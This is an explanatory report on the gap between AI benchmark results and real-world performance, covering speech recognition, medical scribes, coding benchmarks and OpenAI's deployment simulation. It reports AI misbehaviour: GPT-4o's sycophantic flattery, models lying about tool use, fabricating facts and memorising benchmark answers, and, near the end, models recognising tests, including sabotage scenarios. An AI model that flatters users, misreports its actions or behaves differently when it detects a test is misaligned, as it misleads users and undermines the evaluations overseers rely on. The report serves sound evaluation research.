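In *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition*, Koenecke, Nam and colleagues (2020) tested products from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft on interviews with 73 Black and 42 white Americans. They matched the recordings by length and by the speaker's age and gender. The average word error rate was 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers. Microsoft's product had the lowest error rates, at 27% and 15%, and Apple's had the highest, at 45% and 23%.

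The averages understate the practical difference. A transcript with a word error rate above 50% may be useless, and 23% of the recordings of Black speakers exceeded that rate, compared with 1.6% of those of white speakers.

Koenecke and colleagues tested possible causes of the gap in error rates between Black and white speakers. The products' vocabularies contained at least 98% of the words that either group used, and publicly available language models were slightly better at predicting the Black speakers' next words than the white speakers'. But when Black and white speakers said identical short phrases, the gap was just as large. This suggests that the problem is in the part of the software that turns sounds into words, and the researchers recommended training it on more African American speech.

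The Black and white speakers came from separate collections of interviews, so differences in recording could have contributed to the gap in error rates. The results from Rochester, New York, make that less likely to be the main cause. The Black speakers there were interviewed for the same collection as the other Black speakers but used fewer features of African American English, and the median error rate for their speech was only 20%, close to the rate for white Californians.

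### Sentences that nobody spoke

OpenAI released its Whisper speech recognition system in September 2022. Its transcripts were often excellent, but it sometimes added whole sentences that were not in the recording, which researchers call hallucinations.

For *Careless Whisper* (2024), Koenecke, Choi and colleagues ran 13,140 short recordings through Whisper in April and May 2023. Some speakers had aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke, and the others had no speech impairment. The researchers ran each recording twice and checked the differences by hand, because invented text tended to change between runs while correct text stayed the same.

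The study found text invented by Whisper in 187 recordings, or 1.4%. This is probably an undercount, since the method misses any invention that was the same in both transcripts of a recording. Of the 312 transcripts with invented text, 38% contained something harmful, such as violence, a made-up medical condition or a false web address. One speaker described calling the fire department to rescue a father and a cat, and Whisper added a line about a "blood-soaked stroller".

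The recordings lasted nearly 40 hours, so Whisper produced about three harmful inventions for every two hours of audio. If each invention added as many words as the speaker had said, the overall word error rate would rise by little more than one percentage point, and scattered misheard syllables could raise it by as much. But readers can usually tell that a garbled word is a mistake, whereas a fluent invented sentence looks like something the speaker said.

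Whisper invented text in 1.7% of recordings of people with aphasia and 1.2% of the others. Pauses are a likely reason for the difference. Silence or background noise took up 41% of the recordings of people with aphasia and 15% of the others, and Whisper invented text more often when that share was larger.

When the researchers reran the 187 recordings in December 2023, only 12 (6%) still produced invented text, whereas 83% of the earlier transcripts of these recordings had contained some. The inventions varied between runs, so some improvement was expected, but chance cannot explain a drop this large. The researchers credit an update that OpenAI made in November.

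Researchers ran 187 recordings through products from Google, Amazon, Microsoft, AssemblyAI and Rev AI, and found no invented text comparable to Whisper's. This shows that the recordings could be transcribed. It is weaker evidence that the other products never invent text, because the researchers had chosen the recordings on which Whisper did.

### Current systems

Whisper still produces text from audio that contains no speech. *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (September 2026) tested versions of it on 1,810 clips of music, room noise and other non-speech sounds, and reports that it transcribes them as sentences. In a 2025 experiment cited by *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026), the large-v3 version produced text for 40.3% of inputs without speech.

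The 40.3% figure covers only recordings in which any text is an error, while the 1.4% figure from 2023 covers recordings of people talking, so the increase does not mean that Whisper has become worse. A user's rate depends partly on how much silence and noise the recordings contain.

Several remedies work, at least in part:

- *CrisperWhisper* (2024) describes a modified version that produced no harmful inventions on the recordings from the aphasia study, though it got stuck repeating words on 10 of them.
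- *Evaluating Speech-to-Text Systems with PennSound* (2025) used a setting that skips silences when it suspects an invention. In its main trial Whisper had a 9.5% word error rate and added nothing after the recordings ended.
- *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio* (2025) collected Whisper's most common inventions and deleted them from transcripts, which lowered the word error rate.

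These remedies help only if the company running Whisper applies them. Developers have also trained newer systems on Whisper's transcripts, so its faults can spread to those systems.

Speech recognition also struggles with ordinary conversation. *Decoding disparities* tested four systems on conversations between nurses and patients at home. The best, from Amazon, had an average word error rate of 59% and a median of 39%, while Whisper's median was 84%. Some of the errors were words that the software recognized correctly but assigned to the wrong speaker. Short replies also raised the average, with an error rate of 86% for utterances under five words and 37% for those over 11. These errors still matter, because a short reply can be the answer to a question about an allergy, and the reader needs to know whether the nurse or the patient said it.

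### Ontario's test of 20 medical scribes

An AI scribe records a doctor's conversation with a patient and drafts the medical note, which the doctor is supposed to check. Its users are trained, unlike patients who get advice from a chatbot. Doctors in Ontario have long wanted help with paperwork, according to the Canadian radio station CJME. The province approved 20 vendors from which health-care providers could buy scribes.

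The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026), published in May, criticises how the province chose them. The auditor did not test the software. Supply Ontario, the province's purchasing agency, had given every bidder the same two recordings of simulated visits, and medical professionals had assessed the resulting notes. The auditor reviewed their comments on the 20 vendors that won approval:

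| Fault in the notes | Vendors, of 20 |
|---|---|
| Invented information | 9 |
| A different drug from the one the doctor prescribed | 12 |
| Key details about the patient's mental health missing from at least one note | 17 |
| Such details missing from both notes | 6 |

Some of the fabricated details could have affected treatment. According to one note, the doctor had found no masses, although nobody in the recording had discussed this. Other notes included invented blood tests or an invented referral for therapy.

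These are counts of vendors, not error rates for notes. If each vendor submitted one note per recording, there were 40 notes, and between nine and 18 of them (23% to 45%) contained invented information. All the vendors worked from the same two conversations, so a single drug name that was hard to hear could explain many of the 12 wrong drugs. Such mistakes were common across the products tested, but two conversations are too few to estimate how often they happen in clinics.

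The vendors may also have had an advantage because they produced the notes on their own premises. They signed a statement that they had not edited the notes, but the auditor points out that a vendor could have processed a recording several times and submitted the best result.

Supply Ontario gave accuracy 20 of the 530 points in its vendor scoring, or 4%, compared with 159 points for having a presence in Ontario. The approved vendors averaged 12 out of 20 for accuracy. There was no minimum score for accuracy, so a vendor could score zero on it and still reach the overall pass mark of 371.

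The auditor recommended giving accuracy a higher weighting and a minimum score. Supply Ontario rejected the higher weighting, calling the existing balance of criteria appropriate, but agreed to set minimum scores in future. It also said it would consider live demonstrations and explore whether scribes could require doctors to confirm that they had checked each note. The minister responsible, Stephen Crawford, said that medical practitioners will always review the notes before a decision is made, according to 105.9 The Region's *Ontario auditor general finds problems with medical AI transcription tool* (2026). Official guidelines told doctors to check the notes, but the auditor found that the software did not require them to confirm that they had.

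Doctors who use scribes argue in Healthy Debate's *If AI scribes were the test run* that Supply Ontario's reliance on what vendors reported about themselves, and its undervaluing of data security, are more concerning than the content that scribes invented. The C.D. Howe Institute (2026) notes that the audit recommends better purchasing rather than less use of AI. The government says it has acted on some of the recommendations, and the auditor will check progress after two years and after five.

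### An audit of 565 notes

A larger audit followed in August. *One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) tested three unnamed commercial scribes on 142 consultations and obtained 565 notes. The consultations were 57 recordings of British doctors with actors, 45 simulated American visits and 40 scenarios that the researchers wrote, so none involved a real patient. Two products received replayed audio and the third received transcripts.

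AI models did most of the checking. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 read every note 12 times, 11 times for a different kind of error each and once for anything else. It listed 13,678 suspected errors and rated 5,898 of them important enough to pursue. Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then separately reviewed each of those 5,898, with instructions to reject any where they could reasonably defend the note. A third model settled disagreements. The reviewers upheld 618 suspected errors in 177 notes, or 31.3% of all notes.

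The 618 errors include many duplicates and may represent about 265 distinct errors. Some were serious. In a consultation about chest pain, the patient's answer to a question about allergies was inaudible, and one scribe recorded an aspirin allergy. That could lead a doctor to withhold aspirin during a heart attack. Another scribe recorded a blood pressure drug instead of the ibuprofen a patient took for cramps. Two products described physical examinations in notes of telephone calls.

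The test's design may account for part of the 31.3% share of faulty notes. The scribes had no patient records, so they sometimes invented a name, sex or date that a clinic's computer system might have supplied. Without those errors, the share falls to 24.8%. The mix of consultations also matters, since 43.4% of notes from the British recordings were faulty, compared with 18.3% from the scenarios in which the researchers had planted traps. Removing all the scenarios the researchers wrote would raise the overall figure.

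The researchers work for Composo, which sells tools for evaluating AI, so they have a commercial interest in persuading buyers to test more. They do not sell a scribe, and they have published their instructions to the models and the evidence for all 618 findings. However, they withheld the notes and the products' names, so outsiders cannot check the figures for each product.

### How the reviewer's instruction changed the result

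Fox and colleagues then tested how much the result depended on the standard of review. They had Claude Opus 5 review 115 of the notes again, with 1,295 suspected errors. They kept the model, transcripts and settings the same, but now instructed it to uphold a suspected error if a reasonable reviewer would want it corrected before the note entered the record, even if it was minor or arguable.

| Reviewer | Instruction | Suspected errors upheld | Notes with an upheld error |
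|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Reject if the note is defensible | 9.3% | 27.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | Reject if the note is defensible | 17.8% | 54.8% |
| Both, plus a third model for disagreements | Reject if the note is defensible | 10.3% | 27.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Uphold if a reviewer would want a correction | 79.0% | 96.5% |

The 79.0% is a share of suspected errors, not of notes or sentences, so it does not mean that scribes get most things wrong. The last column is closer to what a buyer would call an error rate. The same notes can yield a figure of 28% or 97%. Changing what reviewers looked for made much more difference than adding reviewers.

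The change was largest for errors that call for judgement, such as text under the wrong heading. Under the first instruction, the reviewers upheld 4.3% of complaints about this error, because a misplaced fact is still in the note. Under the second, Claude upheld 88.5% of them. A wrong dose calls for less judgement because it is easier to settle by comparing the note with the transcript.

The standard also affected comparisons between products. Under the stricter test, the reviewers confirmed suspected errors 4.5 times as often for one product as for another. Under the broader instruction, the ratio fell to 1.2 and two of the products swapped places in the ranking. A buyer therefore cannot assume that a questionable standard affects competing scribes equally.

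Human checks did not settle which standard is better. A doctor on the research team agreed with 20 of 21 upheld errors, and an independent clinician agreed with all 12 that she saw. But the two also judged all 13 errors in their samples that the AI reviewers had rejected to be genuine. Either the AI reviewers had rejected many real errors, or clinicians tend to accept whatever errors someone shows them. All 13 were suspected errors that the reviewers had rated highly important, so they provide little evidence about minor ones.

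### Vendors' studies and doctors' own notes

Vendors' results also depend on the standard used. Fox and colleagues describe a 2026 study in which a vendor's own staff examined 385 consultations. An automated reviewer found errors in 24.4% of the AI notes, while clinicians working unaided found errors in 6.2%. Researchers at another vendor reduced the flagged rate on one set of notes from 35.2% to 9.1% by accepting reasonable inferences as supported by the conversation. A third vendor reported that its notes captured 90.2% of the relevant information, but it counted a missing item only if it was major or critical.

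Some studies report the share of sentences with errors rather than the share of notes, which gives much lower rates. In one vendor-linked study, doctors found invented content in 1.47% of almost 13,000 sentences. If these errors were independent, a 30-sentence note would have a 36% chance of containing at least one. Errors probably cluster in bad notes, so the true share of notes would be lower, but an error rate of 1.47% of sentences is closer to a third of notes than it looks.

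A clinic deciding whether to buy a scribe also needs to know how often doctors make mistakes in their own notes. The August audit does not compare AI notes with doctors' notes, but a vendor's 2025 study reported invented content in 31% of AI notes and 20% of doctors' notes for the same visits. The match with the audit's 31.3% is a coincidence, since the vendor used a single yes-or-no question. The difference between AI and doctors is more useful than either percentage because the same question applied to both. The vendor also had little reason to exaggerate a result that made its product look worse.

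In another comparison, 30 raters scored notes written by 11 AI scribes and 18 people for five standard cases, without knowing who or what had written each note. The AI notes scored lower than the human notes on every aspect of quality. AI scribes may still be useful if they save enough time to justify some extra corrections and doctors make those corrections.

None of these studies measured how many errors doctors catch before they sign a note. In one vendor study, unaided clinicians found errors in far fewer notes than the automated reviewer did. This gives some reason for concern, though the software may have flagged things that the clinicians saw and considered harmless. Researchers could measure how many errors doctors catch by giving them notes with known errors and the usual time to check them.

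In Great Britain, an AI scribe that summarises a consultation does not count as a medical device because a clinician reviews the summary. NHS England requires hospitals and practices to obtain the scribe's rate of errors and omissions from the supplier before adopting it, but does not specify how the supplier should count them.

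## Coding agents and the tests they pass

Programming is a convenient subject for AI benchmarks because a computer can run code and check the result automatically, whereas a person has to judge whether a medical note is accurate. The best-known programming benchmark, SWE-bench Verified, tests whether models can repair faults in real software. By February 2026, the best model passed 80.9% of its tasks, but people who maintain such software would have rejected many of the passing fixes they reviewed.

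### How SWE-bench Verified works

A coding agent is a language model with tools that let it open files, edit code and run programs. Each SWE-bench task is based on a fault that a user reported in one of 12 public Python software projects and a fix that the project's maintainers accepted. Testers give the agent the user's report and the code as it stood before the fix.

Two sets of tests then run on the agent's version. The first set fails on the old code and should pass once the fault is fixed. The second set already passes on the old code and should still pass, which helps show that the fix hasn't broken anything else. The agent must pass all the tests without ever seeing them.

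The original SWE-bench, released in 2023, often rejected correct fixes, according to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). For SWE-bench Verified, published in August 2024, OpenAI had three engineers review each of 1,699 problems and kept 500.

Most tasks in SWE-bench Verified are small repairs. In *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, Brand and Denain (2025) report that an experienced engineer could make about 90% of the fixes in under an hour, and that nearly half the tasks come from one project, the web framework Django. Scores also depend on the tools used with the model. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported 57.6% for one of its models, while Brand and Denain measured 33% for the same model with different tools.

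Anthropic and OpenAI have regularly cited their scores on coding tests as evidence of progress, according to the technology news site The Decoder. OpenAI also tracks coding ability under its Preparedness Framework, its policy for managing severe risks from its models, so a misleading score could affect safety decisions as well as sales.

### Fixes that pass the tests but fail review

In March 2026 METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, published a study of whether fixes that passed automatic tests were good enough to use. Four maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest) reviewed 296 fixes by five AI models. METR's counts imply that 265 of these had passed the tests. The maintainers accepted each fix or requested changes without knowing whether a person or a model had written it.

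The maintainers also reviewed 47 human fixes that the projects had already accepted, and approved only 68% of them. METR took this rate as a measure of how much reviewers' opinions vary and divided the approval rates for AI fixes by it. A model with a 34% approval rate would therefore get an adjusted score of 50%. Adjusted approval rates averaged about 24 percentage points below the automatic scores, and METR concluded that maintainers would reject roughly half of the AI fixes that passed the tests.

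Without the adjustment the gap was 35 points, which implies that the maintainers approved only about 37% of the passing AI fixes. Some adjustment is fair, since reviewers who reject a third of accepted human work would probably reject some sound AI work too. But the adjustment is based on only 47 human fixes, so the true approval rate for human work could plausibly be anywhere from 54% to 80%. That would put the share of passing AI fixes that fall short between about 30% and 55%.

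The maintainers rejected some fixes because the code was wordy or ignored the project's conventions. Other fixes broke another part of the software, or passed the tests without properly solving the reported problem. Objections to style do not explain the whole gap. Even when METR counted a fix as successful if the maintainer thought it was more than 80% of the way to being acceptable, the adjusted scores were only about half the automatic ones.

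METR does not claim the models could not write acceptable fixes. Each agent had one attempt, whereas a human contributor usually gets comments and revises, and better instructions might have prevented many of the style complaints. The maintainers also lacked the automatic checks they normally use. On the other hand, METR told the maintainers to ignore missing tests, which a real contributor would have had to write.

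The models dated from mid-2024 to late 2025, so the study does not measure what current models can do. Approval appeared to rise 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly than test scores. But when METR kept only models that led the field at release, the difference shrank to 4.1 points with a standard error of 12.1, which is no real evidence that the gap is widening.

### Faulty tests and remembered answers

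OpenAI announced in February 2026 that it had stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores. It had found faulty tests that lowered scores, and signs of contamination, which raises them. Contamination occurs when a model's training data include the test questions or their answers.

OpenAI looked for faulty tests in 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and OpenAI concluded that 59.4% of them, or about 82, had serious faults. Those tasks make up about 16% of the benchmark, more than the 5–10% that Brand and Denain had estimated from a smaller check.

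The most common fault was a test that required details missing from the task description. In one task, the tests required a function named "get_annotation", a name the description didn't include, so a correct fix that used another name would fail. Other tests checked for work beyond what the description covered. One task described a single fault in a mathematical function, but its tests covered three.

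If all 82 faulty tasks were impossible, a perfect programmer who had never seen the answers would score about 84%. The best models already scored close to that, so further gains could come as easily from memorized answers as from better programming.

The benchmark's tasks come from public projects that many AI developers use as training data. OpenAI had one of its models question three others, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, about the benchmark. For some tasks, each could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem. Gemini 3 Flash did so when given only a task's ID.

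This shows that the models had seen some of the tasks, but not how much that had raised their scores. The best clue to the size of the effect is that GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, which account for 6.2 percentage points of its score. In one of them, the tests required a setting that the description did not call for. The model's written reasoning mentioned that setting and roughly which version of Django had introduced it. A model that has memorized the answer can therefore pass tests that a programmer could not fairly be expected to pass from the description.

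METR's results look more favourable to the tests. Its maintainers reviewed fixes that had failed and found that the tests had rejected valid work in only one of 27 tasks. But that sample is small, and OpenAI had deliberately picked tasks that a model kept failing.

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-Bench Pro, which has longer tasks and showed less contamination. It later withdrew that advice in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, after estimating that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks were broken. Some tests were too strict, as before, and some task descriptions were misleading. Other tests were too lax and let incomplete fixes pass, which raises scores.

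The best score on the 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. The engineers who reviewed the benchmark judged 249 tasks broken, leaving 482 sound ones. A score of 80.3% means about 587 passes, so at least 105 were on broken tasks. Some of those fixes may still have been good, because a broken task is not always impossible. The same faults existed when the best score was 23.3%, so they cannot explain the rise by themselves, and much of it probably reflects better models.

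### Developers who felt faster than they were

Agents work alone on benchmarks, but many programmers use AI as an assistant. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial, run for METR, that tested whether AI saves them time. Sixteen experienced developers listed 246 real tasks in software projects they had worked on for an average of five years. The researchers then randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI. When allowed AI, the developers mostly used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI agent, and Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

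The tasks took 19% longer with AI. The developers had forecast that AI would reduce the time by 24%, and after the trial they still estimated that it had reduced it by 20%, even though the measured result came from working times they had recorded themselves. Outside economists and machine learning specialists were further off, with both groups predicting a saving of nearly 40%.

The slowdown in METR's trial applies to developers who knew their code very well and worked on large projects with strict standards. Fewer than half had used Cursor before. An earlier experiment found a 56% speed-up, but its participants wrote a very basic web server, a task that AI models have probably seen many times in training. At the time of the trial, leading models could solve 40–52% of SWE-bench Verified tasks on their own. METR suggests that its maintainer study makes the slowdown slightly less surprising,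 because code that passes tests may still need a lot of correction.

METR (2026) started a follow-up in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who completed more than 800 tasks.

| | Change in time with AI | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original trial, early 2025 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Follow-up, original developers | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
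| Follow-up, new developers | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

Both follow-up results are compatible with no effect, but METR believes the true savings were probably larger. Many developers no longer wanted to do half their work without AI, and some declined to take part. The pay had also fallen from $150 to $50 an hour. Of those who joined, 30% to 50% said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. One avoided submitting work that would take 20 hours without AI but two hours with it.

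These choices could hide a substantial benefit. If developers held back a fifth of their work, and AI would have halved the time needed for that fifth, a measured saving of 4% would mean a true saving of about 13%. Developers also struggled to record their time when they worked on something else while an agent was running.

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot that avoids some of these problems by giving everyone AI and the same task. Participants had eight working hours to make a model-training script run faster. Those using Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what others achieved in eight with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. This 1.8-fold speed-up compares two models on a single task and does not show how much time either saves compared with working without AI.

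### Success on OpenAI's own research tasks

OpenAI has measured how often agents succeed at the work its researchers give them. In October 2026, agents working without human intervention completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). Agents still needed help with, or failed at, most tasks in both groups.

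These rates are lower than the best benchmark scores, partly because the work is harder than most SWE-bench Verified tasks, which take less than an hour and come with a clear description. Success also depends heavily on the kind of work. From August to mid-October, agents succeeded unaided at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, and at 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models.

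OpenAI warns that researchers may have changed what they delegate, so the rise since March does not measure improvement in the agents alone. If researchers delegated only those two kinds of work, and monitoring grew from 10% to 50% of the tasks, the overall success rate would rise from about 30% to 52% even if the agents had not improved. The rise could also understate the agents' improvement if researchers gave better agents harder tasks of the same length.

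OpenAI is both the developer and the operator here, and outsiders cannot check its records. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) explains that, in earlier data, an AI classifier judged whether each task had succeeded, and OpenAI excluded tasks with uncertain outcomes. OpenAI has since updated its method.

Agents contribute more when people guide them than the unaided rate indicates. In the six months before the September report, more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention. METR's maintainer study allowed no such help, so agents in ordinary use may produce acceptable code more often than they did in the study.

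Researchers at OpenAI value the agents. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that in a survey of 101 people, the median respondent would hypothetically give up 40% of their team's staff for three months of access to frontier agents. Others complained in interviews about "AI slop" and the agents' poor research judgement. METR's first trial is a reason not to treat such a survey as a measure of time saved.

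Anthropic estimates that its Claude models led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. "Led" means that Claude completed most of a task from a broad instruction under human supervision, so the figure is not a success rate. The estimate also relies partly on Claude's own ratings.

Completing more tasks also does not guarantee proportionally more finished software. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* describes a study in which developers with AI tools wrote much more code than those without, but did not release new software at a correspondingly higher rate.

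## Safety tests of language models checked against real use

It is harder to check in advance how a chatbot will treat its users than to check whether an agent's code runs, which a computer can do. Developers test language models for harmful and dishonest replies before release, but most of these tests can't show how often such replies will occur in use. OpenAI has tried to forecast those rates and compared its forecasts with real conversations. It predicted some changes in the rates well and got others badly wrong. Models can often recognise a test, which makes good results harder to trust.

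### The flattering version of GPT-4o

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Researchers call this tendency to please "sycophancy". ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

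OpenAI checks such updates in several ways before release:

- Stored test questions measure skills such as mathematics and coding, as well as conversation and personality.
- Safety tests look mainly for harm that a malicious user could do with the model, and for bad answers on subjects such as suicide.
- Experienced staff chat with the model to see how it behaves.
- A small number of users try the new version in an A/B test, and OpenAI looks at their ratings and how they use it.

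OpenAI also tests whether its most capable models could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and asks staff and outsiders to try to provoke harmful behaviour from them.

OpenAI's update did well on the stored questions, and the trial users seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. No release test measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's rules for its models discourage it. The company relied on the users' reactions and released the update, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

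The user trial was unlikely to reveal this fault. OpenAI had started training the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which it believes can favour agreeable replies. OpenAI also uses the same kind of ratings to judge A/B tests. A model that had learned to please users would do well in such a trial whether or not its flattery was good for them.

The model's sycophancy became clear after two days of ordinary use. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on Sunday night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. It promised to add sycophancy tests and to let behaviour problems block a release even when user ratings are good. The original tests may have correctly measured what they covered, but none covered sycophancy, and sycophancy tests will not catch other faults.

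### Why hard prompts cannot give a rate

Developers often test safety with prompts that earlier models handled badly. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety report for that model, says that error rates on these prompts "are not representative of average production traffic".

Hard prompts are still useful. If a model gives a harmful reply once in 10,000 conversations, a random sample of 1,000 will probably contain none. A thousand hard prompts might produce dozens of harmful replies, enough to compare two versions of the model. But the rate in ordinary use also depends on how often people send such prompts, which the test does not measure.

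Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, an OpenAI study, give both kinds of figure for GPT-5.4:

| Disallowed content | Share of replies to hard prompts | Rate in real use, per 100,000 replies |
|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 21.0% | 63.4 |
| Graphic violence | 16.9% | 13.7 |
| Sexual content | 6.7% | 110.2 |
| Help with non-violent crime | 0.0% | 11.4 |
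| Extremism | 0.0% | 4.6 |

On the hard prompts, GPT-5.4 produced graphic violence more often than sexual content, but in real use sexual content was eight times as common as graphic violence. No single conversion factor would therefore turn the test rates into the rates in real use. None of the four models in the study failed on the extremism prompts, but the failure rate in real use ranged from 0.1 to 4.6 per 100,000.

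Other developers' test scores have the same limitation. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) says that Beam, the company's first open-weight model, refuses or redirects 88.9% of harmful requests. If 1% of users' requests were harmful and resembled those in the test, Beam would comply with about 111 harmful requests per 100,000 total. If 0.01% were harmful, it would comply with about one.

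### Replaying conversations with an unreleased model

Williams and colleagues tried to forecast the rates directly. Their method, called deployment simulation, has five steps:

1. Take a random sample of recent conversations with the current model and cut each one off after a user's message.
2. Have the unreleased model write the next reply.
3. Search the new replies automatically for unfamiliar kinds of misconduct.
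4. Use an AI grader to count each known kind of misconduct, and treat its rate as the forecast.
5. After release, apply the same grader to real conversations with the new model and compare the rates.

The researchers analysed about 1.3 million conversations with GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 from August 2025 to March 2026 and tracked 20 kinds of misconduct. Eleven involved harmful content or unhealthy interactions, such as harassment or encouraging a user's delusions. Most of the other nine were forms of dishonesty, such as inventing the results of a web search.

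The researchers first checked whether simulation could predict if a kind of misconduct would become more or less common. When the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 cases (92%), compared with seven (54%) for the hard prompts. This comparison covers only the nine kinds of disallowed content for which OpenAI had hard prompts.

Simulation's advantage over the hard prompts depends partly on one category, extremism. Three of the hard prompts' six errors were in this category, where they produced no failures from any model and so could not predict a change. This is a real weakness, but it was counted as three errors. Without extremism, simulation was right in nine of ten cases and the hard prompts in seven. With smaller changes included, simulation was right in 20 of 27 cases and the hard prompts in 16.

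Predicting the actual rates was harder. These are some of the results for GPT-5.4, per 100,000 replies:

| Kind of misconduct | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help with violent crime | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

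Overall, the forecasts from simulation were no more accurate than assuming that GPT-5.4 would have the same rates as GPT-5.2. The researchers had registered as their main hypothesis that the forecasts would be more accurate. Simulation came closer for 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but for only 3 of the other 9. A developer cannot know before release which categories will change, so it cannot choose the better method for each.

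However, assuming that the old rates will continue can never warn a developer of a change. Simulation correctly indicated that lying about tools would roughly triple, which a developer would want to know before release.

The largest relative error was for calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had searched for information. It was 21 times as common as forecast. Williams and colleagues attribute the error mainly to differences between the simulated setup and the real one, and say they have since fixed the likely main cause. The forecast for fabricated facts was off by a smaller factor but a larger absolute amount, 195 replies per 100,000 compared with about 34 for calculator hacking.

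Across 60 comparisons, forecast and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. This correlation makes the forecasts look more accurate than they are, because some kinds of misconduct are always much more common than others. For example, GPT-5.2's rates have a correlation of about 0.87 with GPT-5.4's on the same scale.

### How far the forecasts can be trusted

Nine of the 13 cases behind the 92% come from earlier releases that the researchers forecast in hindsight. For GPT-5.4, they registered forecasts before its release in March 2026, but these were not significantly more accurate than estimates from either the hard prompts or the previous model's rates. The forecasts in the table come from a more realistic simulation that they ran after the release but before looking at the results. This order guards against fitting the forecasts to the results, but OpenAI could not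 have used these forecasts to decide whether to release the model.

The main results also leave out much of what people do with OpenAI's models. They exclude business accounts, temporary chats, conversations with attached files, OpenAI's coding product and other companies' software built on the models. They also exclude users who did not let OpenAI use their data to improve its models.

OpenAI graded its own models, using GPT-5 to label both the simulated and the real replies. If GPT-5 missed half of all lies about tools in both sets, the forecast would still match the outcome. The close match in that category therefore shows that the simulated replies predicted what GPT-5 would label as lies, but it doesn't establish how often the model lied.

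Outsiders can run a rougher version of the method. Williams and colleagues tried it with WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. The average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for OpenAI's recent data. Outsiders could also use WildChat to compare several companies' models, though it may work less well for models not made by OpenAI.

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) says the method cannot be expected to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. A failure that happens once in ten million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million, but it would happen about 100 times in a billion. Developers still need hard prompts and deliberate attempts to provoke such failures.

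OpenAI now includes these forecasts in its safety reports. In the GPT-5.6 report, it predicted that disallowed sexual content would rise from 0.05% to 0.07% of replies. OpenAI also said there that it could not fairly check its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5 because it had changed the simulation too much. The method is attractive mainly because anyone with the data can compare forecast and outcome, so OpenAI will need to keep the measurements comparable between releases.

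### Recognising a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that someone is testing it. Researchers can measure it by showing a model a transcript and asking whether it came from a test, or by looking for unprompted mentions of testing in the model's written reasoning.

Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 whether transcripts came from tests, and also checked how often its reasoning mentioned a test of its alignment, meaning whether it behaves as its developers intend. The model labelled at least 98.9% of transcripts from conventional tests as tests, but only 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones. Its reasoning mentioned an alignment test in 1.2% to 26.8% of samples from tests designed to reveal misconduct such as scheming, compared with 0.018% in real conversations.

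The figure of almost 100% includes mathematics and programming tests, which makes it less worrying. The model recognized obvious clues such as exam-style questions. Its mistakes on real conversations mostly involved people who were trying out the model or wanted help with school assignments.

The 5.1% comes from GPT-5.2 continuing its own past conversations. An unreleased model would continue an older model's conversations and might detect the difference in style. This seems to have little effect, at least on unprompted mentions of a test. When GPT-5.4 continued GPT-5.2's conversations, 2.7 of every 100,000 replies mentioned a test, compared with 2.2 in real use.

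Even in a realistic setting, the task itself can reveal to a model that it is being tested. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. Models acted as research assistants in a simulated AI company and had opportunities to sabotage safety research. They could barely distinguish the simulation from real use on ordinary coding tasks, but they recognised the sabotage scenarios as tests much more often.

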